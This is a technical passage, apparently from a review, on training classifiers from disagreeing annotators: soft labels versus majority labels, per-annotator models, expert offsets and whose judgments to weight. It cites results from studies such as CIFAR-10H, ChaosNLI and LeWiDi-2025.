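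This is exactly the cross-entropy of the model against the soft label. Training on the soft label therefore has the same objective as giving every vote its own row in the training file, provided that each case keeps its total weight. The average loss again splits into two parts:

**average loss = −Σ pₖ log pₖ + Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)**

The first sum is the entropy of the votes, which no model can reduce. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the model from the experts, which is zero only when q equals p.

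The table compares predictions for a case on which the pool splits 60–40 in favour of "no".

| Predicted chance of "no" | Squared loss, all votes | Squared loss, majority label | Log loss, all votes | Log loss, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | **0.48** | 0.32 | **0.67** | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.0002 | 1.85 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | **0** | infinite | **0** |

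If 60% of experts vote yes, the prediction that minimizes squared loss is 0.60, whether the model is trained on the individual votes or their average. Training on the majority label changes the best prediction to 1. Moving a prediction from 0.60 toward 1 therefore lowers the loss against the majority label but raises it against the votes.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, defend soft labels partly with a claim about the reverse divergence, Σ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ), where p is the vote shares and q is the model's output. For votes split (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), they wrongly state that it is lowest when the model puts everything on one class, at (1, 0, 0). The reverse divergence there is log(1/0.6), or 0.51, but at q = p it is zero, the lowest value a divergence can take. The reverse form does favour a single peak when q has a restricted shape, for example when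 one bell curve must approximate a distribution with two humps. A classifier doesn't have that restriction, because it can output any set of probabilities over the classes.

The mistake does not affect their experiments, which use the ordinary divergence. A better reason to prefer the ordinary form is that its model-dependent part is linear in the vote shares, so it can be averaged over single votes. The reverse form takes the logarithm of the shares, so it becomes infinite whenever the model gives any probability to a class that nobody on a small panel chose.

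### What majority labels teach a model

A majority label from a small panel depends partly on luck, so a model trained on such labels does not always learn to predict with certainty. Suppose the pool of experts splits 60–40 on each of many cases that the model cannot tell apart, and the dataset builder draws a new panel for each case. A model trained on the majority labels learns how often a panel's majority is "no".

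| Experts per panel | Panels with a "no" majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

Soft labels from the same panels would teach the model to predict 60% in every row. With majority labels, paying for more experts per panel makes the model worse at predicting one expert's vote, because its probabilities are calibrated to the panel's majority vote.

No one can undo this from the labels alone. If 68% of the labels are "no", they may come from panels of five drawn from a pool split 60–40 or from single experts drawn from a pool split 68–32. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) proves more generally that, unless the analyst knows how many people voted and how their vote probabilities depend on the case, different sets of vote probabilities can produce the same majority labels.

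An analyst who knows the panel size can convert 68% back to 60%, but the conversion gets harder as panels grow. With 101 experts, a 60–40 pool has a "no" majority 98% of the time and a 70–30 pool more than 99.99% of the time, and distinguishing frequencies so close to 100% takes many cases. Cheng and colleagues show that this difficulty grows without limit as the number of experts increases, whatever method the analyst uses.

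### How quickly each method learns

Cheng and colleagues also compare how efficiently the two kinds of label teach a model which class is more likely. In their setting, each case has a list of features x, and a list of weights θ turns the features into a score, s = θ·x. Each of K experts then votes "yes" independently with probability

1/(1 + e^(−s))

The direction of θ determines which cases have a positive score, and so which class is more likely. Its length determines how quickly the votes approach unanimity as cases move away from the boundary at s = 0. Predicting the more likely class requires only the right direction, but calibrated probabilities also require the right length.

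The table compares a logistic regression trained on every vote with one trained on the majority labels. It shows how their results depend on K when there are many cases and the features are normally distributed. "Variance" means the variance of the estimated direction, and the entries omit constants.

| | All votes | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, model of the votes is right | 1/K | 1/√K |
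| Variance, model of the votes is wrong | does not shrink with K | 1/√K |
| Length of the weights | does not grow with K | too long by about √K |

When the model is right, the regression on all votes also recovers the correct length of the coefficient vector, and doubling the number of experts per case improves the estimate of its direction as much as doubling the number of cases.

The factor of √K in the length arises because majorities amplify small leads. Near the boundary, an expert votes "yes" with probability about ½ + s/4, where s is the score. The share of "yes" votes in a panel of K experts has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√K), so a lead of s/4 is about s√K/2 standard deviations. The majority therefore behaves as if the score were about √K times larger, and the regression fits weights that are too long by that factor.

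Learning is slower for a related reason. A vote carries information about the boundary only if it could plausibly have gone either way. Single votes are uncertain over a wide band of cases, but the majority of a large panel is uncertain only where s is within about 1/√K of zero, which covers about 1/√K of the cases. With n cases and nK votes, the majority labels therefore carry about as much information as n√K votes. With 100 experts per case, using only the majority label loses roughly nine-tenths of the information.

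The loss from using majority labels depends on how many cases split the experts almost evenly. If most do, a model learns almost as fast from majority labels as from the separate votes. If very few do, a large panel's majority labels can become perfectly separable by a line, which makes logistic regression on them unstable.

### When the model of the votes is wrong

If the experts' vote probabilities don't follow a logistic curve, the probability that the regression fits for each case differs from the true one, by the same amount for every expert who judges that case. Adding experts averages out the randomness in their votes but does not reduce this error. The error acts as noise that varies from case to case, so only adding cases reduces its effect on the direction.

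Majority labels avoid most of this problem. Far from the boundary, a large panel almost always picks the likelier class, whatever the exact vote probabilities are. Close to the boundary, any smooth curve is nearly straight. The shape of the curve therefore hardly matters, and the variance keeps falling as 1/√K. A hospital could reasonably prefer majority labels if it wants only the likelier class, has many votes per case and doubts its model of the votes, but it should not use the probabilities learned from those labels.

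Cheng and colleagues also describe a way to get the faster rate without knowing the curve in advance. The analyst estimates the curve, or each expert's reliability, and then uses that estimate to fit the classifier to all the votes. This method assumes the experts share one boundary and differ only in how reliably they vote. The assumption fails for ophthalmologists with different standards for treatment, and their votes may require separate models.

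The theory's main predictions held on real votes. Cheng and colleagues used 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 votes on each. Training on all the votes gave lower classification error and better calibration than training on majorities. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with about 50 votes per photograph. Using all the votes instead of majorities made little difference on the full collection, where more than 80% of the images had unanimous votes. It was again better on the 441 images with at most 90% agreement.

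### Neural networks trained on vote shares

In *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) published CIFAR-10H, a set of votes on 10,000 images, and showed the benefits of training image classifiers on them. They also tried drawing a single vote as the target. *Same Target, Different Basins* later compared this method with soft labels in a more controlled way. It trained a network from scratch on 8,000 of the images and tested it on the other 2,000, with ten runs per method. Its sampled-vote method drew a new vote for each image on every pass through the data.

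| Training target | Log loss against the votes | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 0.575 | 85.7% |
| Soft label | 0.510 | 0.356 | 86.9% |
| Sampled votes | 0.505 | 0.352 | 87.0% |

In every row, the log loss minus the divergence is about 0.154, the entropy of the votes. Soft labels cut the total loss by 30% and the divergence, the part that a model can reduce, by 38%. The differences between soft labels and sampled votes are small enough that they could be due to chance, which is expected because the two methods have the same expected objective.

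Singh and colleagues compared soft and majority labels on three datasets. One was a subset of CIFAR-10H chosen to include more contested images. ChaosNLI contains pairs of sentences, and annotators judged whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. POPQUORN contains politeness ratings in five classes. They trained small networks on features from larger, frozen models, with ten runs per method.

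| Dataset | Votes per case | Accuracy, majority → soft | KL divergence, majority → soft | Reduction in divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H subset | 50 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 | 32% |
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 | 13% |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 | 16% |

All three reductions in divergence are statistically significant, and they average 20%. The abstract reports an average of 32%, but that is the figure for the CIFAR-10H subset alone. Accuracy improved significantly only on ChaosNLI. The uncertainty of the soft-label models also followed the annotators' disagreement more closely. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and that of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28.

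Even the accuracy gain on ChaosNLI may depend on the model. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* used the same dataset but fine-tuned a whole language model, which gave much higher accuracy. Soft labels reduced the divergence from 0.226 to 0.136, a larger proportional gain than Singh and colleagues found, but the change in accuracy, from 76.9% to 77.8%, could be chance. Soft labels therefore consistently improve predictions of the vote shares but don't reliably improve predictions of the winning class.

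Preliminary experiments in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) suggest that soft labels can help a model pick the class on a very subjective task. At least three people read each of 1,482 tweets and judged whether it contained an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Using soft labels instead of majority labels improved detection, most of all on the tweets where annotators agreed least.

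### Cheaper ways to soften a label

*Label smoothing* discourages overconfidence without extra votes by mixing each majority label with an equal share for every class. With three classes and 30% smoothing, every label becomes 80% for the majority class and 10% for each of the others. Collecting extra votes would be unnecessary if soft labels worked only by discouraging overconfidence.

The ChaosNLI study tried five strengths of smoothing. The best reduced the divergence to 0.175, achieving more than half of the improvement from soft labels. However, smoothing left the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement over sentence pairs between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as for plain majority labels. Soft labels raised it to 0.64.

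Splitting the test pairs into thirds by disagreement shows why. With 30% smoothing, the divergence was 0.177 on both the clearest third and the most contested third, while soft labels gave 0.121 and 0.167, respectively. Smoothing at 50% did slightly better than soft labels on the contested pairs, at 0.143, but much worse on the clear ones, at 0.265. Soft labels also kept their advantage when the researcher built them from 80 annotators' votes and tested the model against the other 20, so the advantage does not come from learning the quirks of the test annotators.

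A model can also generate soft labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) tested this in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, using deliberately ambiguous digits that an earlier project had drawn with one neural network and labelled with another. They showed people the images and asked, for each digit from 0 to 9, whether the image could be that digit. The most common human answer differed from the generated label for about a third of the images. Networks trained on the generated labels learned them easily but predicted human uncertainty poorly.

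### Corrected labels and soft labels

Extra votes can also correct mistakes in a dataset, so a researcher who replaces old labels with new vote shares may credit the shares with an improvement that a new majority label would also have brought. To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues collected about six judgments per image on a sample of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the images. The team then trained networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and soft labels from the same judgments.

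The test against MNIST's original labels is useful because those labels come from the writing process, so there is a fact about which digit each image shows. On images where people disagreed, the three networks had these accuracies:

| Network | New majority label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| Two hidden layers | 56.4% | 60.2% |
| LeNet, a small image network | 69.8% | 73.7% |

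Soft labels therefore improved accuracy somewhat beyond the gain from correcting labels. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that the larger benefits are better calibration on difficult images and more consistent results across training runs. The comparisons on CIFAR-10H, ChaosNLI and POPQUORN similarly avoid the problem because their majority and soft labels come from the same votes.

Some researchers have enough votes for soft labels but use them to filter the data instead. Sucar and colleagues worked with Galaxy Zoo, in which volunteers sorted 667,944 galaxies into six classes, with about 38 votes per galaxy. They kept majority labels, which they considered more direct to train on, and trained on galaxies above various levels of agreement. Accuracy exceeded 99% with high agreement but was low on the most difficult galaxies. They also found a trade-off between a stricter filter and the amount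 of training data. With soft labels, they could have kept the contested galaxies without treating their majority labels as certain, though the study did not test this.

### Soft labels from a few votes

Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their votes is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of it. That is reasonable for the votes of the whole pool of annotators, but POPQUORN has 6.7 votes per text, so its recorded shares are still a noisy estimate of the pool's shares.

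Suppose the pool splits 90–10 on a case and five people vote. There is a 59% chance that nobody picks the minority class, which gives it 0% in the soft label, and a 33% chance that exactly one person does, which gives it 20%. No panel of five can give it 10%, but the average over many panels is still 10%, so the noise does not bias the best prediction. The expected squared distance between the soft label and the pool's shares is (1 − ‖p‖²)/K, just as the mean of K numerical judgments has a variance of v/K. But a large network can memorise each noisy label instead of learning the average over similar cases.

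Sampled votes may reduce that danger. *Same Target, Different Basins* simulated small panels by drawing votes at random from the CIFAR-10H shares, then tested the models against the full shares.

| Votes per image | Loss, soft labels | Loss, sampled votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 |

The expected objective is the same, so the difference must come from how training proceeds. A plausible explanation is that a sampled vote keeps changing, while a soft label is the same noisy target on every pass, so the network can eventually fit it exactly. Consistent with this, going through each image's votes in a fixed order worked as well as drawing them at random. In a separate test with the full vote shares, keeping each sampled vote for 50 passes instead of one raised the loss from 0.503 to 0.669.

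The evidence for an advantage is still weak. It comes from one dataset with five runs per setting, and none of the differences remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The loss for soft labels rises between 25 and 50 votes, which suggests that these figures are noisy.

Another remedy is to add a fraction of a vote, known as a pseudo-count, to every class. If ten people split 9–1–0 over three classes, adding a third of a vote to each gives 85%, 12% and 3%, so no class has a share of zero. On ChaosNLI, ten votes with these pseudo-counts gave a divergence of 0.137, almost the same as 100 votes without them.

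The number of votes needed also depends on what the model is for. The ChaosNLI study measured how much of the improvement from replacing majority labels with 100-vote soft labels remained with fewer votes and no pseudo-counts.

| Votes per sentence pair | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in tracking disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

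The divergence depends mostly on the leading class's share, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Tracking disagreement also requires the smaller shares, which small panels often miss. In the 90–10 example, the whole pool's votes have an entropy of 0.33, while five-vote soft labels have an average entropy of 0.22.

These percentages are probably somewhat optimistic for a project with a small budget, because the study used all 100 votes on a separate set of pairs to decide when to stop training. The study also kept the number of sentence pairs fixed, so the table does not show whether a dataset builder who can afford 10,000 votes would get a better model from, say, 1,000 pairs with ten votes each or 2,000 pairs with five.

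## The case for modelling each expert separately

Two panels can have the same vote counts on every case and still disagree in very different ways. Suppose five ophthalmologists, A to E, vote on whether each of five patients needs treatment, and every patient gets two "yes" votes.

| Patient | "Yes" votes, first panel | "Yes" votes, second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | A, B | C, D |
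| 3 | A, B | A, E |
| 4 | A, B | B, C |
| 5 | A, B | D, E |

The first panel has two stable camps. A and B would treat every patient, and the other three specialists would treat none. In the second panel, each specialist would treat two patients. The soft label is 60% no and 40% yes for every patient in both panels, so a model trained on soft labels learns the same thing from each. Agreement statistics that use only vote counts, such as Fleiss' kappa, are also identical. But in the first panel, a patient's treatment depends entirely on which specialist they see, and a second opinion from the same camp would always match the first.

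The pool variance v is a lower limit on the full loss only for a model that makes one prediction per case. With "yes" coded as 1, v is 0.24 for every patient here. A model given each specialist's identity can predict 1 for A and B and 0 for the others, which reduces the full loss to zero on the first panel. On the second panel, identity alone does not help, because each specialist says yes 40% of the time. The model would also have to learn which patients each specialist would treat.

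### One output per expert

Training a separate model for each expert leaves each model with little data. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, instead started from BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, and gave it a separate output layer for each annotator. Each label trains the shared BERT model and the output layer of the annotator who gave that label, and missing labels add nothing to the loss. They got a single answer by taking a majority vote over all the outputs, including those for annotators who never saw the text.

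They tested this on 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had checked for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. The F1 score, out of 100, is high only if a model finds most of the hateful posts and raises few false alarms.

| Method | F1 against majority label | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One model, majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| 18 separate models | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
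| Shared model, 18 outputs | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

The method did less well on a set of Reddit posts labelled for six emotions by 82 annotators, some of whom had given fewer than 100 labels. It beat majority-label training on two of the six emotions. After the researchers removed annotators with fewer than about 1,000 labels, it was ahead on four, but each time by less than a point, which is less than the variation between runs. The method helped more consistently with predicting disagreement. On nearly every task, the variance of its outputs tracked the annotators' disagreement better than a standard model's uncertainty did.

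### Learned expert embeddings

Separate outputs become impractical with thousands of experts. A model can instead learn an *embedding* for each expert, a list of numbers that represents how that person tends to answer. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) adds this list to the text's embedding, and a shared output layer turns the sum into a prediction. The training file has one row per judgment, with the text, the annotator's identifier and the answer. A user can average the predictions over all the identifiers to get one for the whole pool.

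Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, tested a similar method on eight datasets. The table covers the five with more than 50 annotators. It gives BERT's accuracy at predicting a particular annotator's label, first from the text alone and then from the text with annotator embeddings.

| Task | Labels per annotator | Annotators seen in training | New annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
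| Hate speech | 60 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 74.9% → 73.9% |
| Emotion | 2,361 | 63.0% → 70.0% | 62.9% → 62.0% |
| Humour | 133 | 54.3% → 58.2% | 54.3% → 53.5% |
| Sentence inference | 24 | 40.8% → 44.2% | 40.8% → 40.3% |
| Sentiment | 41 | 47.1% → 60.2% | 43.9% → 40.8% |

The embeddings can improve accuracy substantially over the text-only model for annotators seen in training, even with few labels from each, as in the sentiment data. For new annotators, accuracy falls slightly below that of the text-only model. Deng and colleagues reasonably describe most of these losses as minimal, but the embeddings still help only with annotators seen in training.

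### Choosing a panel at prediction time

A model of individual experts lets its user decide after training whose judgments to combine. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a model for rating the toxicity of comments. Its data contained 107,620 comments, each with five ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The 17,280 annotators also stated their gender, race, politics and other traits. The model combines embeddings of the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups, and is trained on individual ratings with squared loss.

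The user then specifies a panel, such as six women and six men. The software draws 100 panels that fit the description, predicts every member's rating, averages the ratings within each panel and reports the median of the 100 averages. Although this figure is a median, it is close to the mean rating of the chosen population and does not represent the population's median member.

The model's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier trained on combined labels. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using individual identities. The standard classifier had its largest error, 1.12 points, for Black annotators, and the model reduced this to 0.65.

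Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design panels. The 16 panels they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data, and changed about 14% of the standard classifier's decisions. Some of those changes may be due to the new model rather than the panels, because the comparison did not include the new model with the dataset's original mix of annotators.

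### When experts see different cases

Modelling experts separately can also correct the mean. Assume that

**judgment = case effect + expert offset + noise**

where the offsets average to zero over the pool, so the case effect is the pool mean. Suppose the pool is two ophthalmologists, a severe one whose risk estimates are 0.2 above the pool mean and a lenient one whose estimates are 0.2 below it. Leave out the noise, and let each see two of three patients.

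| Patient | Pool mean | Severe expert | Lenient expert | Average of recorded judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The recorded averages rank the patients in exactly the wrong order. A model trained on these averages learns to reproduce them, so the bias affects its predictions as well as the value of the loss. Keeping the judgments separate does not help if the model ignores who made them, and neither does adding more patients assigned in the same way.

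The correction is possible because both experts judged patient 2. Their judgments differ by 0.4, so their offsets must also differ by 0.4. Since the offsets sum to zero, they are +0.2 and −0.2, and subtracting each expert's offset from that expert's judgments recovers all three pool means.

Without patient 2, the only judgments are 0.5 for patient 1 and 0.3 for patient 3. If the experts' offsets are d and −d, the pool means are 0.5 − d and 0.3 + d, and every value of d fits the data perfectly. At d = 0 patient 1 has the higher risk, and at d = 0.2 patient 3 does. Each additional patient seen by only one expert adds one judgment and one unknown, so adding such patients never determines d.

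With more experts, the overlap can be indirect. If A shares a patient with B, and B shares another with C, the offsets of A and C can be compared. Economists face the same problem when they separate the effects of workers and firms on wages, which they can do only if enough workers change jobs. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) states the general rule that each disconnected part of the network needs its own arbitrary reference point.

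Weak links between experts make the estimates of their offsets less accurate. If the noise in each judgment has a standard deviation of 0.1, one shared patient estimates the difference between two experts' offsets with a standard error of 0.14, and ten shared patients reduce this to 0.045. If A and C share no patients, but each shares one with B, the standard error for the difference between A and C is 0.2. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (2016) shows that the accuracy of an individual's estimated effect depends on how well that individual is connected to the rest.

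If the model predicts the case effect from patients' features, experts can be compared using similar patients instead of shared ones. This works only if the features capture whatever determined which expert saw which patient. If a clinic sends its sickest patients to one specialist and the records don't show how sick they are, the model will attribute the effect of their illness to the specialist's severity as a rater.

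*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) applies the additive model to review scores from NeurIPS 2014, a machine-learning conference. According to *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), relative to the variance of paper quality, the variance was 0.19 for the reviewers' offsets and 1.01 for the noise. Offsets therefore explain only about 16% of the variance between reviewers of the same paper. The rest includes any differences in taste that depend on the paper, which a constant offset cannot capture.

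The NeurIPS model also assumes that offsets follow a bell curve around zero. This assumption lets the model produce an answer even when reviewers share no papers, but the answer may be wrong. For the two patients without overlap, the model would split the gap between the experts and the patients, and still rank patient 1 above patient 3.

Real experts can differ by more than a constant offset. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), which concerns similar models for scoring exams, points out that a rater's severity may vary between the people being rated and change during a session. Some experts may also spread their scores over more of the scale than others. Calibrating two experts against each other then requires at least two shared cases, because one case cannot determine both the offset between their scores and the difference in spread. *Least Square Calibration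 for Peer Review* (2021) uses at least two shared papers to calibrate a pair of reviewers.

### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested predictions of individual labels and of label distributions on the same texts. Fifteen teams took part. The sarcasm data had 872 annotators and the irony data had 506, while the same four people labelled each of the two smaller datasets, on paraphrases and sentence inference.

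For individual labels, the scores below are error rates or, on rating scales, average errors as a fraction of the scale. For distributions, they are Manhattan distances (the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares) or, on rating scales, earth mover's distances. Lower is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset and target | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Most frequent answer |
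|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, individuals | **0.156** | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
| Sarcasm, distribution | **0.746** | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 |
| Irony, individuals | **0.289** | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 |
| Irony, distribution | **0.422** | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
| Paraphrase, individuals | 0.119 | 0.134 | **0.080** | 0.362 |
| Paraphrase, distribution | 1.200 | 1.120 | **0.983** | 3.231 |
| Inference, individuals | 0.270 | 0.228 | **0.124** | 0.345 |
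| Inference, distribution | 0.449 | 0.382 | **0.233** | 0.595 |

The top three systems overall at LeWiDi-2025 all predicted individual annotators' labels first and then combined them into distributions. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, prompted a large language model with examples of an annotator's past answers. Opt-ICL combined such examples with fine-tuning, while twinhter trained a smaller model on pairs of texts and annotators.

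The result suggests that predicting individuals is a good way to predict the distribution, but doesn't show that it is the best way, because the teams also used different language models and training data. Another team, PromotionGo, used no information about annotators and statistically tied with Opt-ICL on the irony distribution, with a score of 0.428.

Predicting individual annotators' labels was also hard when there were many annotators. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of the irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent answer. The gains were much larger on the datasets with four annotators. Those annotators had also written explanations of their labels, which all three leading systems used, so the scores may not carry over to datasets that contain only labels.

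### Sexism in Arabic comments

*What Majority Labels Hide* gives a more controlled comparison because it trained the same models on majority labels, soft labels and individual labels. Its data are 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Within each dialect, the same three native speakers labelled every comment.

The scores in the table are averages over two language models and the three dialects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The Manhattan distance is twice the error in the predicted share of "sexist" votes.

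| Training target | Macro-F1 against majority label | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.751 | 0.508 |
| Soft label | 0.751 | 0.486 |
| One output per annotator | 0.755 | 0.470 |

The differences in Macro-F1 could all be due to chance, and so could most of those in Manhattan distance. The scoring may also have favoured the individual outputs, because the study counted each as a yes-or-no vote but used probabilities for the other two methods. Manhattan distance rewards medians, as absolute error does, so rounding to whole votes can lower the distance.

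The bigger change was in which comments the models predicted well. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but further from them on unanimous comments in six. Less extreme predictions would have this effect even if the model could not tell contested comments from unanimous ones. Lowering a prediction from 0.95 to 0.80 reduces the error if two of three annotators said "sexist" and increases it if all three did.

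Individual outputs caused smaller changes, which depended on the setting. When the models trained on one dialect, predictions moved further from the annotators on contested Saudi and Egyptian comments. Predictions moved closer on unanimous comments, but clearly only for Egyptian. When one model trained on all three dialects, the only clear change was an improvement on contested comments for one of the two language models. The individual outputs disagreed with one another on 21–33% of comments, close to the annotators' 25–34%, but often on different comments from the ones that divided the annotators. Labelling every comment as contested would have given a higher F1 score for finding contested comments than the outputs' disagreement did.

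### Few labels per expert

An obvious objection is that most experts judge too few cases for a model to learn their views. The usual reply is *partial pooling*, which treats experts as different but related, so that an expert with little data gets an estimate close to the average. In the additive model, if the case effects are known and the expert has judged n cases, the best estimate is

**offset = average deviation × n / (n + noise variance / offset variance)**

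The NeurIPS figures give a variance ratio of 1.01/0.19, or 5.3. Each reviewer had about four papers, so the estimate keeps 43% of a reviewer's average deviation. With 40 papers each, it would keep 88%.

Xu and Jurgens conclude that partial pooling is the most successful approach in the work they survey. Shared output models and embeddings are both forms of partial pooling, since experts share most of the model's parameters. However, Xu and Jurgens compared published results from different datasets rather than testing the methods side by side.

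Another option is to group experts who often agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) models clusters of annotators and reports better results than majority labels or individual models. Choosing informative cases to label may also help. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites work by Kanclerz and colleagues in which a few labels per person on highly controversial texts were enough for personalised models to beat general ones.

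### New experts

Embeddings fail on new annotators, which matters if a hospital wants to predict what a newly hired specialist will say. LeWiDi-2025 does not show how serious this problem is, because every annotator in its test data also appeared in training. *L2CU* (2026) proposes matching each new person to one of several learned profiles, but the person must still label some cases first. The profiles also describe how annotators depart from a consensus label, so the method treats those departures as errors.

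A hospital that only wants the pool mean can average the model's predictions for the specialists in its training data. The accuracy of that average depends on how many specialists there are. If offsets have variance τ² across the pool and the dataset has J randomly chosen experts, their average offset has variance τ²/J, however many cases they judge. With three annotators per dialect, even a million Arabic comments would be little evidence of how other speakers judge sexism.

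### Privacy

Modelling each expert separately requires records of who gave which answer, and sometimes personal details. Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover private traits, such as sexual orientation, from a system like theirs. Leaving out demographic details reduces this risk and may lower accuracy only slightly. The Opt-ICL team found that annotators' past answers greatly improved predictions while demographics barely helped, although another team in the competition did benefit from using nationality and ethnicity.

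Removing names does not always protect reviewers' privacy. *On the Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in Peer-Review Data Analysis* (2020) considers conferences that publish each paper's scores but keep its reviewers secret. Outsiders then can't estimate reviewers' offsets, because they don't know which scores came from the same person. If the organisers estimate the offsets themselves and publish each score with its correction, all of a reviewer's scores will carry the same correction, which could reveal that they came from one person.

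### Whose judgments count

Anyone who models each expert separately must still combine the predictions if a decision needs one answer, and the choice of weights can change that decision. Suppose one group of people would rate a comment's toxicity at 0.2 on average and another group at 0.7. The average is 0.3 if 80% of the annotators come from the first group, and 0.45 if they are split equally between the groups. A platform that removes comments above 0.4 would keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second.

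When answers can be checked, designers have reason to give more accurate experts more weight. Whether a comment is offensive can't be checked in this way, so critics can object that choosing a panel lets the designer choose the verdict. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, but they reply that ordinary training also weights people, according to who happened to label the data. In their dataset, the average panel was 74% White.

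A model that gives only one answer can also agree with some people more often than others. In the Arabic study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with two of the three Moroccan annotators on 83–85% of comments and with the third, who labelled far fewer comments sexist, on 73%.

Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their panels so that the people affected can challenge it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, go further and argue that the weights given to different groups should be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. Measuring a model's accuracy for each group can inform that decision but cannot replace it. Xu and Jurgens note that most fairness evaluations in this field report gaps between groups without stating what a fair outcome would be.

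## Can expert error be told apart from legitimate disagreement?

A model that learns each expert's judgments also learns each expert's mistakes. The ophthalmologist who put the patient's risk at 1.0 may have misread the scan, or may treat this stage of the disease earlier than colleagues do. A model should probably ignore the 1.0 in the first case and might need to learn it in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires data beyond the number itself.

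### Four parts of a judgment

The additive model that corrects for severe and lenient experts treats everything beyond the case and the expert's offset as noise. A fuller version divides that remainder in two:

**judgment = case value + expert offset + particular view + momentary noise**

The case value is the pool mean, and the offset is the same as before. The particular view is a further, lasting difference in how the expert judges this case, perhaps because the expert worries more than others about one kind of bleeding. Momentary noise is whatever would change if the expert judged the case again on another day.

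*Within-expert noise* is the variance of the momentary part. *Between-expert disagreement* is the variance of the offset and the particular view together. If the parts are unrelated, these two variances add up to the pool variance, averaged over cases.

The three views of disagreement differ on what counts as error. Someone who wants one right answer treats the offset, the particular view and the noise all as error. Someone who wants to predict the next specialist's answer needs all three, because that answer will be noisy too. Someone who models experts one by one wants to keep the offset and the particular view but remove the noise.

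Common names for these parts can make a settled difference of opinion sound like a fault. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies the terms of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book on noise to cancer care. An oncologist who always outlines larger treatment areas than a colleague shows "level noise", while unusual responses to particular tumours are "pattern noise", which includes momentary variation. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calls every persistent tendency of a judge "bias".

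### Which data separate the parts

| Data | Variances it separates | Variances it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment per case, cases assigned at random | Offset | Case value, particular view, noise |
| Several experts judge the same cases once | Case value, offset | Particular view, noise |
| One expert judges the same cases twice | Noise | Case value, particular view |
| Several experts judge the same cases twice | All four | None |

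The first row assumes that each expert judges many cases. In the third row, the expert's offset is the same for every case, so it adds no variance, and nobody can tell how large it is.

Suppose specialists A and B estimate the risk for two patients and do so again two months later.

| Patient | A, first round | A, second round | B, first round | B, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
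| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

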